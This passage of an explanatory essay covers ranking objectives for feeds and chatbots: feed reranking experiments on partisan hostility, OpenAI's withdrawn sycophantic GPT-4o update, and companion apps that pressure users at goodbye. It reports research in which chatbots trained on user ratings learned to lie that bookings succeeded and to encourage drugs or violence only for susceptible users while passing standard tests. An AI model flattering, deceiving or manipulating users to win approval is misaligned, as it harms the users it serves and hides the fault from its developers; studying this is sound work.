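Moving or replacing the posts reduced animosity, but a chronological feed reduced it about as much. People who saw no feed had the least animosity, though not significantly less than people whose feeds moved or replaced the posts. The simplest explanation is that ranking political posts by engagement made people more hostile, and the new rankings avoided most of that increase. None of the feeds changed people's support for undemocratic practices such as rejecting election results.

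A platform might still prefer moving a few posts over switching to chronological order, because time spent on Facebook and Instagram fell so much in Meta's chronological tests. Jia and colleagues found no significant loss of viewing time when they moved anti-democratic posts down. Democrats were more satisfied with that feed than with the engagement feed, and Republicans were about equally satisfied with both. People liked the warnings less because they saw them as a threat to free speech.

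Jia and colleagues then had GPT-4 rate the posts in place of researchers. In an experiment with 558 people, ranking by GPT-4's scores reduced animosity by 0.25 standard deviations. GPT-4's totals correlated at 0.75 with the researchers' totals, but its ratings of support for undemocratic practices agreed with theirs no better than chance.

### A field experiment on X

Reading 60 political posts in seven minutes is unlike normal social media use. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested the approach on people's own X feeds during the 2024 American presidential campaign (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, 2025). Their 2024 preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, describes the experiment in detail.

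The 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that intercepted each feed before it appeared. A language model checked the political posts for the same eight attitudes, and the system targeted any post that expressed at least four. These posts made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw. After three days without changes, the extension moved such posts far down some participants' feeds and added extra ones to others' for a week. Each group had its own control group with an unaltered feed.

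People who saw fewer of these posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, while those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are uncertain, and the true warming could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 4 degrees. In short surveys inside the feed, anger also changed by about 5 points and sadness by about 4 on a 100-point scale, both in the expected directions, but these emotional effects had disappeared by the final survey.

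Piccardi and colleagues compare the change in warmth to about three years of growing hostility between American parties. This makes a small number easier to picture, but they measured warmth one day after a week-long experiment, while the growth in hostility was a lasting change across the whole country. They did not test whether the effect persisted. The participants were partisans who were paid to take part, used X on a computer and saw at least some politics there.

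Even so, the result adds to the earlier comparisons on Facebook and Instagram, because Piccardi and colleagues changed the ranking of only one kind of content. In those comparisons, a chronological feed had no significant effect on hostility towards the other party, but switching to chronological order changes many things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out.

The effect on engagement is less certain. According to the preprint, neither change had a statistically significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that people with the cleaner feeds spent slightly less time on X and gave fewer likes. The preprint also reports that people liked a smaller share of posts in the cleaner feed (4.2%) than in the unaltered one (5.0%). A small loss of engagement therefore seems more likely than none. It might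 stay small partly because political posts expressing these attitudes got no more engagement than other political posts.

### Whose values are these?

Nadia and Tom chose their own sliders, whereas participants in the field experiment agreed to take part but did not choose to see less partisan hostility. About three-quarters of them noticed no effect on their experience. Jia, who worked on both projects, told Northeastern University that concerns about censorship had led the team not to remove any posts. The effect on readers was little different from removal. People in the group shown less hostility could still reach the posts by scrolling far enough, but they saw 91% fewer of them.

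The argument for reducing hostile posts without each user's request is that hostility affects other people. A man who enjoys insults aimed at the other party suffers little of the harm they do, and the timeline built from Twitter users' answers suggested that ranking by his stated preferences would not reduce them. If a society has an interest in its citizens tolerating each other, somebody has to represent that interest in the ranking, because users' own choices may not.

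But the eight attitudes involve political judgements. Jia and colleagues' raters gave a post a higher animosity score if it used partisan name-calling or contained "emotion or exaggeration". An angry but accurate warning that a governor was closing polling stations could lose its place in the feed under that rule. Opposition to bipartisan cooperation also counts as an anti-democratic attitude, yet a voter may sincerely believe that her party should refuse a particular deal. The effects on warmth did not differ between Democrats and Republicans, which is reassuring about bias between the parties, but the ranking could still penalise people in either party who hold unpopular views or express them angrily.

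The experiment also shows how easily someone could misuse the method. Adding around eleven hostile posts a day was enough to make people colder towards their opponents, and a platform owner who wanted that result would only need to reverse the sign of a weight. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues likewise acknowledge that a platform or government could use their own system to impose values on a population.

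Another concern is that users could have too much control, since they could mute every value they dislike. One proposed remedy is a democratically set limit on how far anyone's settings can depart from those of the wider population. The limit would keep some posts that express tolerance in a devout traditionalist's feed, even if she had asked to remove them all. A gentler approach to partisan hostility would be to reduce it openly and let users opt out, but the people who most enjoy attacks on the other party would probably be the first to do so.

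## Can a chatbot trained on users' approval serve their interests?

Chatbots usually collect a cruder signal than sliders for values, such as the thumbs-up or thumbs-down that ChatGPT's users can give an answer. OpenAI gets these ratings free from the people who asked the questions. In April 2025 it released a model trained partly on them and withdrew it within days, even though users' own ratings might seem better evidence of whether a chatbot has served them than the comparisons used in standard chatbot training. Those comparisons come from paid annotators, who mostly judge answers to other people's questions.

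### The update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, on Friday 25 April. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it was more likely to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. OpenAI said it also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday the company could see a problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

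The update combined several changes, including the new reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Adding a signal to a weighted sum reduces the relative influence of the others, even if their weights stay the same. But OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment, and its accounts do not separate the effect of the clicks from that of the other changes.

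In OpenAI's tests before release, the model generally did well on fixed sets of questions, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests the company used to decide on a release measured it. OpenAI launched the model because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

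The trial with users was poorly suited to catching the problem because it relied on the same kind of evidence as the training. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If people tend to approve of flattery, a model trained on their approval will flatter them more and then do well in a trial that measures approval. The testers' unease was more useful because it was not part of what the model was trained to optimise.

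OpenAI now says it will block a launch over problems with a model's personality or honesty even when user trials go well, and that it is adding tests for sycophancy. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily, but did not explain how the company would measure it. OpenAI also promised a choice of personalities, because a single default could not suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. That helps people who dislike flattery, but it could also let people who like flattery choose more of it.

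OpenAI still considers the clicks useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, thought that using thumbs-up data at all was risky because nobody understood all the ways it could fail.

### What chatbots learned from simulated users

Some of those ways had already appeared in simulations. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small chatbots on ratings from simulated users. They started with a safety-trained version of Meta's Llama 3. In each round, the chatbot talked to users played by other language models, which marked conversations as good or bad. Training then made the well-rated behaviour more likely.

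In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book a flight or other ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. They gave the chatbot poor ratings when it admitted the error. After training, it often claimed that the booking had gone through, or tried to talk the user out of the trip, for example by asking whether she really wanted to go to New York in that weather. In another setting, users told a chatbot acting as a therapist that they wanted to take drugs, steal or hurt someone, and gave it good ratings for supporting these plans. The chatbot learned to encourage them within a few rounds of training.

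It is unrealistic to assume that every user would reward harmful encouragement, so Williams and colleagues reduced the share of susceptible users to 2% in the therapy setting. The chatbot then learned to give suitable advice to most people and harmful encouragement to the susceptible few. It identified them from background descriptions suggesting that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The result also held when the descriptions did not include gullibility.

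An invented example shows why training on average approval can favour this. The table gives the share of answers that each group approves of.

| What the chatbot does | Other users (98%) | Susceptible users (2%) | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone good advice | 80% | 20% | 78.8% |
| Encourages everyone | 10% | 90% | 11.6% |
| Encourages only susceptible users | 80% | 90% | 80.2% |

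Treating the two groups differently gets the highest average approval. A company that watched only that average would see it rise by 1.4 percentage points and might take this for a small improvement.

Standard tests were not much better at detecting the change. Chatbots that had learned harmful behaviour often scored no worse than before on public tests of sycophancy and toxic language. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the difference in scores disappeared. A general test is unlikely to contain the cues that trigger the behaviour.

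Williams and colleagues tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training. Even when these made up to three-quarters of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, though they improved the chatbot's scores on the public tests. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations often worked better. In the booking setting, however, the chatbot trained with the filter stopped lying but learned to steer people away from booking, which is harder to notice.

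The researchers decided how the simulated users would rate each answer, so their experiments show what training can do when ratings are exploitable, but not how common such ratings are. They got similar results with other models of up to 27 billion parameters, which are small by commercial standards. They cite a concurrent study by Wen and others as partial support from real people. In that study, ordinary training on human feedback led models to mislead raters about whether factual answers and computer code were correct.

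Ratings from users carry an extra risk because training on them can favour tricks suited to the person giving the rating. A user reveals her worries and opinions as she types, and a chatbot with a memory may have months of them stored. It usually has no information about an annotator, so training on annotators' ratings can favour only tricks that work on annotators in general. OpenAI has not reported that the withdrawn model treated susceptible users differently, but average ratings would not have shown whether it did.

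### Flattering advice about quarrels

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested flattery on people. The researchers first measured how common it was in 11 models, which on average affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on whether they behaved badly. The researchers used only posts where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

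In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report testing the models between March and August 2025, so the rates may not describe current chatbots. Their version of GPT-4o dated from November 2024, so the April 2025 update cannot explain its flattery.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being the person Reddit readers had judged to be in the wrong in one of four disputes, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own past with a chatbot over eight exchanges. The table compares people who got approving replies with people who got disapproving ones.

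| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with the tone of the reply varied | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, with the reply's supposed author varied | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Their own dispute, in a live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

Willingness to repair covered apologising, doing something to improve the situation and changing one's own behaviour. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies from the chatbot apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approving ones. Neither a warmer or more neutral tone nor telling participants that a human had written the reply made a significant difference to these judgements.

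People preferred the advice that made them less willing to apologise. They rated approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and trusted their source more. In the first and third experiments, they were also 13% more likely to say they would use the model again for similar questions.

The experiments compare two extremes. In the live chat, Cheng and colleagues instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified and "morally unacceptable". They left out a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as approval. Some people may have given the disapproving chatbot low ratings because it was harsh, and a tactful one that questioned their behaviour might have scored higher. Later experiments on warmth and accuracy are relevant to this possibility.

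Participants in the live chat were also asked to discuss fairly minor conflicts in which it was unclear who was at fault. Some may have been right, and the approving chatbot may have spared them a needless apology. The experiments with imagined disputes are better evidence of bad advice because outside readers had already judged who was in the wrong. None of the three experiments tracked whether participants later made peace with anyone.

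### Why approval is a poor guide to good advice

Suppose a woman misses her sister's graduation dinner because she stayed late at work, and asks a chatbot whether she needs to apologise. It tells her that she had every right to put her job first. She feels better and gives the answer a thumbs-up. Her sister is hurt by the lack of an apology and calls less and less over the next year. The thumbs-up stays in the training data and is never corrected to reflect what happened afterwards.

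Collecting more ratings wouldn't help if most people share her preference for approval, because a reward model trained on their ratings would only predict that preference more accurately.

The advice can also change the person who rates it. After one conversation, participants in the experiments were more convinced that they were right, which gave them more reason to think well of a chatbot that agreed with them. This is a milder case of the problem in Carroll and colleagues' example, in which Bob came to like the conspiracy theories that a system had fed him. In their preprint, Cheng and colleagues also found that participants called the approving chatbot fair or objective about as often as the disapproving one, so users may be unable to recognise flattery and rate it lower.

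When a user asks for advice about a quarrel with her sister, the answer can affect them both, but only the user rates it. In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues found that the approving replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. Even if a chatbot served its user's interests perfectly, it could still be unfair to the other people she asks about.

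Users' approval is a better guide to their interests when they can check an answer before they rate it. Someone who asks why a spreadsheet formula fails can try the correction at once, so a thumbs-down is good evidence that it didn't work. A chatbot that falsely claims to have booked a flight can get a good rating because the user won't discover the lie until later. Personal advice is harder still to judge, since a user who follows advice not to apologise may never learn what would have happened if she had.

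### Are return visits a better measure?

A company could measure whether people come back, not just whether they approve of a response at the time. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for*, published in August 2025, says the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also says OpenAI tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to".

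Return visits are still a form of engagement, since they show what users do rather than whether they benefit, but they avoid some faults of viewing time. A chatbot that pads its answers might keep people reading longer but annoy them so much that they don't return the next day. OpenAI says that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. If ChatGPT explains someone's blood test in two minutes and she returns a month later with the next one, counting returns measures its usefulness better than counting minutes.

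Return visits are a poor measure of how much good each visit did. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user comes back as long as she expects any benefit, so she returns whether a visit is worth 5 to her or only 2.

Flattery may even increase return visits. The participants who preferred approving advice said they were more likely to return for more of it. They said this minutes after a conversation, and some might have changed their minds if the advice had gone wrong. Still, their answers suggest that a company could not rely on return visits to correct the bias in thumbs-up clicks. The withdrawn version of GPT-4o had looked good in the kind of trial that OpenAI judges partly by patterns of use.

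How often someone should return to a chatbot also depends on why they use it. Daily visits are a good sign when a programmer uses it for work, but they are harder to interpret when a man asks every night whether his ex-wife was to blame for the divorce. If the chatbot helped him settle the question, he would stop asking, and the company would record fewer visits.

OpenAI argues that its interests match its users' because people whom ChatGPT helps will pay for a long-term subscription. Payment is stronger evidence than a click that a product helps someone, because it costs the user money, but people also pay for things they wish they could give up. The argument is weaker for a chatbot that carries advertising, because the company can show more ads to people who stay longer, whereas a subscriber who pays a fixed monthly price brings in no more money by staying another ten minutes.

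At the same time, OpenAI announced changes that might reduce how much people used ChatGPT. The chatbot would suggest breaks during long sessions. When someone asked whether to leave her boyfriend, it would ask questions to help her think it through instead of giving a verdict. A user who wanted a quick answer might well give that response a thumbs-down.

### Replies to a goodbye

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer conversation with an invented friend, partner or fictional character. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) notes that most of these apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases or advertising, all of which give companies a reason to keep people talking. Of the six apps the paper examined, PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai carried advertisements.

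People often say goodbye before closing a chatbot. A study of real conversations on three services found farewells in between 12% and 23% of them, and the proportion rose above half in some of the longest. A farewell signals that the user is about to leave while the app still has time to reply.

De Freitas and colleagues held 200 short conversations on each app, with GPT-4o writing the user's side, and ended each one with a message such as "I think I'll log off now". They checked the reply for attempts to keep the user there. The replies included complaints that the user was leaving too soon, suggestions that the user was abandoning the character, and hints about a secret or a photograph.

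| App | Replies that used emotional pressure |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five is 37.4%. Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and its result shows that a companion app can let users leave without pressuring them to stay. The audit can't show why the others did not. Engineers may have trained them to keep users from leaving, but a language model could also have learned clingy behaviour from romantic fiction, and may be more likely to show it when playing one of the dramatic characters that some of these apps offer.

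De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the pressure works by having 1,161 people chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then send a goodbye. When the companion replied with a plain farewell, participants stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.2 messages on average. When it replied "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Other kinds of pressure, including a plea not to leave and a role-played grab at the user's arm, kept people for 42 to 63 seconds.

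Curiosity kept people talking when the chatbot promised one more thing, and anger led them to send more messages after every kind of pressure, often to tell the chatbot off. Enjoyment did not explain the extra time. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued, and in three-quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many did so politely, and one reassured the chatbot that it had been "more than enough".

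A minute and a half is a short time, and these were paid participants who had said goodbye when the researchers told them to. A further experiment produced a more worrying result. In it, 1,137 people read one of the exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app. On a scale from 0 to 100, the plain farewell scored 46, the plea 70 and the grab 74. The promise of one more thing scored 43, which was not significantly different from the plain farewell, although people saw it as more manipulative.

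The trick that prolonged conversations most, promising the user something, gave people no clear reason to leave the app. A company that tested these replies and tracked both time spent and intention to return would probably keep the replies that make a promise and drop those that grab the user.

### Loneliness and compulsive use

Companion chatbots can do some good. In Harvard's podcast *When lonely hearts turn to AI*, De Freitas describes research in which people felt less lonely after talking to a caring chatbot than before. The loneliest people benefited most. The relief was gone by the next day, but it returned each time people used the chatbot over a week.

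Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, took the same pattern as a sign of addictive technology, because someone who wakes up lonely again has a reason to go back for another dose. Short-lived relief doesn't prove that a technology is addictive, since a phone call to a friend may also cheer someone up for only an evening. It matters more whether time with the chatbot replaces time with people or makes it easier, and a one-week study can show little about this. De Freitas distinguishes between what the technology can do and what an app with other incentives will do with it. He would like AI companions to encourage people to go out and talk to others.

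We cannot tell from the number of daily visits whether a chatbot is serving a user's interests. A man might visit less often if his evening chats gave him the confidence to join a walking club, and more often if he had given up seeing anyone else.

Some people say they return to chatbots against their own wishes. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments by people who described their own chatbot use as addictive. Of these, 197 reported specific symptoms. In that group, 55% said that chatbots dominated their thoughts or behaviour, 32% that their use interfered with the rest of their lives, and 23% that they had failed to cut down. One person kept deleting the app and downloading it again. A company could mistake each new download for a sign that the user found the product worthwhile.

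Shen and colleagues could sort 224 of the entries by type. In 125, people were absorbed in role-play and invented worlds, in 86 they were attached to a chatbot as a friend or partner, and in only 13 they were caught up in endless questions and answers. The researchers attribute much of the appeal to how easily people get exactly what they want. Some people also blamed the chatbot's constant agreement, and one described getting hooked on its compliments because of low self-esteem.

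These numbers don't measure how common compulsive use is, because the researchers searched for posts about addiction and kept only those in which people reported having the problem. Popular comments were also more likely to be included. Many of the writers described loneliness or excessive daydreaming, and their accounts can't establish whether these came before the compulsive use, or whether the chatbot worsened them or only gave them an outlet. Addiction to chatbots is not a clinical diagnosis, and some researchers doubt that the evidence of harm justifies the term. *Frictionless Love* (2026) covers far more posts (248,830 from seven Reddit communities), but it also relies on people who chose to write about their AI companions.

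The sample is still enough to show that people can return to a chatbot without wanting to. It also includes evidence of deliberate design. *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?*, UBC's account of the study, describes a message that Character.ai displays when people try to delete their accounts, warning that they will lose "the love we shared". The message is an automatic pop-up on the account page, so the company can't attribute it to a chatbot improvising in character.

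A company could ask users whether their frequent visits are welcome. Kleinberg and colleagues propose surveying users about the time they regret, which would suit chatbots too, with an extra question about whether users have tried to cut down. Someone attached to a flattering companion chatbot might sincerely answer that she regrets nothing, but someone who kept deleting the app would probably report both regret and attempts to cut down.

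## How can empathy, creativity and cooperation be weighed against one another?

OpenAI trains its chatbots on several signals at once, and a designer could add scores for empathy, creativity and cooperation to such a mix. To weigh these qualities, the designer must first express each one as a number. That number is a proxy, and no choice of weights can fix a score that measures the wrong thing.

### Turning each good into a score

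Psychologists divide empathy into cognitive empathy, which means working out how someone else is doing, and motivational empathy, which means caring enough to help (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, 2026). Neither is easy to detect in a chatbot's reply, but friendly wording is. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained chatbots to sound warm and measured the result. A preprint of the work, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), describes the measure, which gives high scores to text that sounds like a friend. It uses GPT-2, an older language model, to compare how probable a text is after the words "The friend said" and after "The stranger said".

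Suppose a man tells an AI system that his father keeps falling and asks how to comfort him. The system could reply that this must be hard for them both, or it could ask whether the father has started taking new tablets, because some cause dizziness. The second reply shows more understanding of the father's situation and might do more good, but the first would probably score higher for warmth.

Scores for creativity often measure novelty. In the Divergent Association Task, a test of creative thinking, participants list words that are as unrelated as possible. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) reports that "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the 30 most common answers in all three families of language models tested. Each model's ten most common words made up about a quarter of its answers. A list containing both words looks original the first time, but much less so after a hundred people have received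 it.

Measuring creativity by novelty alone also ignores usefulness. A random string of letters is new, but nobody would call it creative. Some researchers therefore reward usefulness along with novelty and surprise, according to the survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026).

Agreement is an imperfect measure of cooperation, though it is the easiest to count, because a colleague who points out a mistake may cooperate better than one who just agrees. Cooperation can also harm others, as when two shops agree to raise their prices at their customers' expense. An agent that always goes along with others is also easy to exploit. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) cites studies in which ethical constraints made language models more cooperative but also more vulnerable to selfish partners.

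Mohamed and colleagues use three games in which cooperation takes different forms. In one, some players must put themselves at a disadvantage by pulling a lever so that others can leave a room. In another, players must clean a river so that apples will grow. In the third, they must leave some apples uneaten so that more grow back. None of the games requires players to agree with one another. Researchers usually score such games by results such as the players' total reward.

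### Why no weights select the middle reply

Even perfect scores leave the problem of combining them. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot for a poem to read at her father's funeral, and it can write one of three:

| Poem | Empathy | Creativity |
|---|---|---|
| Tender, but made of familiar phrases | 10 | 0 |
| Fairly tender, with one fresh image | 4 | 4 |
| Startling, but careless of the mourners | 0 | 10 |

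A weighted sum gives empathy a weight w and creativity a weight 1 − w:

- The tender poem scores 10w.
- The middle poem scores 4w + 4(1 − w) = 4, whatever the value of w.
- The startling poem scores 10(1 − w).

The tender poem scores at least 5 if w is 0.5 or more, and the startling poem scores more than 5 if w is lower. One of them therefore always beats the middle poem, whatever the weights. A rule that picks the poem with the highest lower score does select the middle poem, because its lower score is 4 and the other poems' lower scores are 0.

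All three poems are on the Pareto front, the set of options for which no good can be raised without lowering another. A fourth poem scoring (3, 3) would not be on it, because the middle poem is better on both goods. Weighted sums can select only options on the parts of the front that bulge outwards. If the middle poem had scored (6, 6), it would have had the highest weighted sum for any w between 0.4 and 0.6.

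A chatbot could also give half its users the tender kind of poem and half the startling kind. Its average would be (5, 5), which beats the middle poem on both goods. But the woman needs a single poem for a funeral, and if she gets the startling one, a better average across all users doesn't help her. Averages make more sense for a feed, where the same reader sees dozens of posts, and some can comfort her while others surprise her.

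The rule that maximises the lower score avoids this problem when the designer applies it to each poem, because it then selects the middle one. If she applies it to the chatbot's average scores, it selects alternation, because 5 is more than 4. The standard objective for training chatbots is an average over many replies, so a designer who wants every user to receive a balanced reply has to add that requirement separately.

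### What the scale changes

A weight can't be interpreted without knowing the scale of the score it multiplies. If an engineer marks the same poems for creativity out of 100 instead of 10, the startling poem's 10 becomes 100. With equal weights, it now scores 50 overall, while the middle poem scores 22 and the tender one 5.

The result also depends on how the marks are spaced. Replacing every score with its square root keeps the poems in the same order on each good, but with equal weights the middle poem now scores 2 and the extremes about 1.6, so the weighted sum selects it. Whether a weighted sum can select the middle poem therefore depends on whether a 10 for tenderness is worth two and a half times as much as a 4. Raters rarely have such a ratio in mind.

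Reward models add another difficulty, because only the differences between their scores have meaning. If a developer added 100 to every creativity score, a weighted sum would still choose the same poem. But the rule that maximises the lower score would now choose the tender poem, because empathy would always be the lower score.

The gaps also reflect how much raters agree. If 88% of raters pick the same poem as the warmer of two, but only 62% pick the same one as the more creative, the reward models will learn a gap of about 2 for warmth and 0.5 for creativity. With equal weights, warmth then counts four times as much, although higher agreement doesn't make it four times as important.

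### Warmth against accuracy

Increasing one good can also unintentionally reduce another. Ibrahim and colleagues took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and instructed GPT-4o to rewrite them in a warmer style while keeping the meaning and facts the same. They trained five language models on the rewritten replies, then tested the models on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

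The original models answered 4% to 35% of the questions incorrectly, depending on the task. The warm versions were wrong more often on every task, by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions and 4.9 on general knowledge. The researchers also added a sentence or two to the questions, such as a statement that the user felt sad or believed a wrong answer.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
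|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference towards the chatbot | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Training in itself did not cause the errors. When the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, concise style, their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Most of the warm models did as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the problem.

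A reply can easily be both kind and correct. For example, a chatbot can tell a sad user that it is sorry about her bad week and that the Earth is round. The conflict between warmth and accuracy probably comes from the text that models learn from, since people often soften the truth to spare each other's feelings, and raters may reward the same habit. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of kind disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists. They leave open whether either would work. The models they tested date from 2024, and commercial developers may use more careful methods, so the error rates are a poor guide to current chatbots. The experiment still shows that designers can't assume accuracy will stay the same when they give warmth more weight.

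### Better stories, but fewer kinds

Creativity is hard to reward because a reward model scores one answer at a time, and variety only shows across many answers. If a chatbot writes the same charming story for a thousand children, every copy can earn a high score.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares the quality and variety of answers from Olmo 3, a family of language models whose developers published versions from each stage of training. The researchers generated 16 answers to every prompt with each version. On story prompts, another language model rated the fully trained versions' stories above the untuned model's in more than 97% of comparisons. But the variety of meaning in their stories fell by 63%, and the effective number of different stories among the 16 fell from 6.9 to 2.6. In one version, the variety of wording rose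 even as the variety of meaning fell, so a creativity score based on wording would have improved.

Other versions skipped the usual training stages and learned only from automatically scored tasks. They kept almost all the variety, but their stories were no better than the untuned model's, winning only about half of the comparisons, so neither kind of training came out ahead on both variety and quality.

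Part of the cause lies in people's choices. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, found that annotators systematically favour familiar text. The objective then magnifies majorities. Suppose 60% of people prefer a poem that rhymes and 40% prefer one that does not. The reward model learns a gap of about 0.41 between them. If the chatbot starts out equally likely to write either, maximising the usual objective, in which τ sets the penalty for moving away from that starting point, gives

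odds of a rhyming poem = (0.6 / 0.4)^(1/τ)

With τ = 1, the chatbot rhymes 60% of the time, matching the population. With a weaker penalty of τ = 0.1, the odds of rhyming are about 58 to 1, so it rhymes 98% of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves a general result of this kind for groups whose preferences conflict. It proposes splitting the penalty in two so that developers can control variety separately from closeness to the starting model.

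Preference comparisons are only one cause of lost variety. In one branch of Olmo 3, the models lost 62% of their variety earlier, while learning from example answers, and just another 4% during the comparisons. In a second branch, the losses were 38% and 23%. Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, which are no loss. On one set of programming problems, the drop was 38% as large when Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct programs.

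Researchers also disagree about how serious the problem is. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argues that language models give very similar answers to open-ended questions. It collected 25 people's judgements of each answer and found that reward models often misjudged answers on which people's tastes differed. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that the similarity measurements used a weak standard. The answers were more alike than answers to unrelated questions, as would be expected, and nobody collected human answers for comparison. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that models can also be more varied than the text they are meant to match, so more variety is not always better.

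The easiest way to get more varied answers is to ask a model for several at once. Zhang and colleagues also ask it to give a probability with each answer, but *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) finds that this works no better than simply asking for all the answers. Schaeffer and colleagues find that prompting reliably raises measured variety. However, it may not restore all the variety that was lost. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained to follow instructions told less varied stories than untuned ones, even when asked for several different stories at once, and that the gap grew with model size.

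Springer and colleagues changed the training instead. Their models learn to write a short plan, such as a topic and some characters, before each text. Later training teaches them to answer well from a given plan without changing how they choose plans. This method reduced the loss of variety by a factor of up to six. It works because the designers worked out which part of the model's behaviour they wanted to change, which they would not have learned by putting a higher weight on novelty.

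### Giving an agent a share in others' rewards

The simplest way to make an agent cooperate is to add other agents' rewards to its own. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, did this with a single weight, s:

new reward = s × own reward + (1 − s) × average reward of the others

They trained seven agents in the game where apples grow back only if some remain. Selfish agents ate the last apple in each patch, and soon there was nothing left. The researchers then lowered the weight s in steps. At s = 0.33, where each agent still counted its own reward three times as much as any other agent's, the agents stripped the patches and the group earned 295 on average. At s = 0.29, where each agent counted its own reward two and a half times as much, they left apples to regrow and the group earned 540. Lower values brought no further gain.

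The river game needed a lower s, of about 0.25. In a third game, about mushrooms, sharing rewards didn't help, because selfish agents already did best by eating the kind that benefited everyone. Even within one game, agents that had never learned to play selfishly against others began to cooperate at a higher s than agents that had. No single weight on other agents' welfare was right for all these cases.

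A high total can also hide an unequal split of rewards and work. Mohamed and colleagues trained five agents on the river game. When each agent's reward included the others' average reward, the group collected 1,530 apples, the most of any method. But the poorest agent got none, and the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. Another objective penalised agents for being ahead of or behind the others, based on each agent's own estimate of how the rest were doing. The total was about 12% lower, but every agent ate about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning.

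The researchers compared these outcomes using Nash welfare, which is based on multiplying the agents' rewards instead of adding them, so one very low reward greatly lowers the result. Nash welfare was 70 for the group with the highest total reward and 270 for the group that shared. Multiplying would also select the middle funeral poem, since 4 × 4 is 16 and 10 × 0 is 0.

Penalising inequality can backfire. In the apple game, agents could fire a beam that deducted 50 points from the target. When inequality-averse agents saw each other's true rewards, they either almost stopped harvesting or shot at one another, and the group ended with an average total of −1,935. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) reports that when agents had unequal rewards, the poorer agents attacked the richer ones because hurting them narrowed the gap. Changing how the objective measured fairness removed that incentive.

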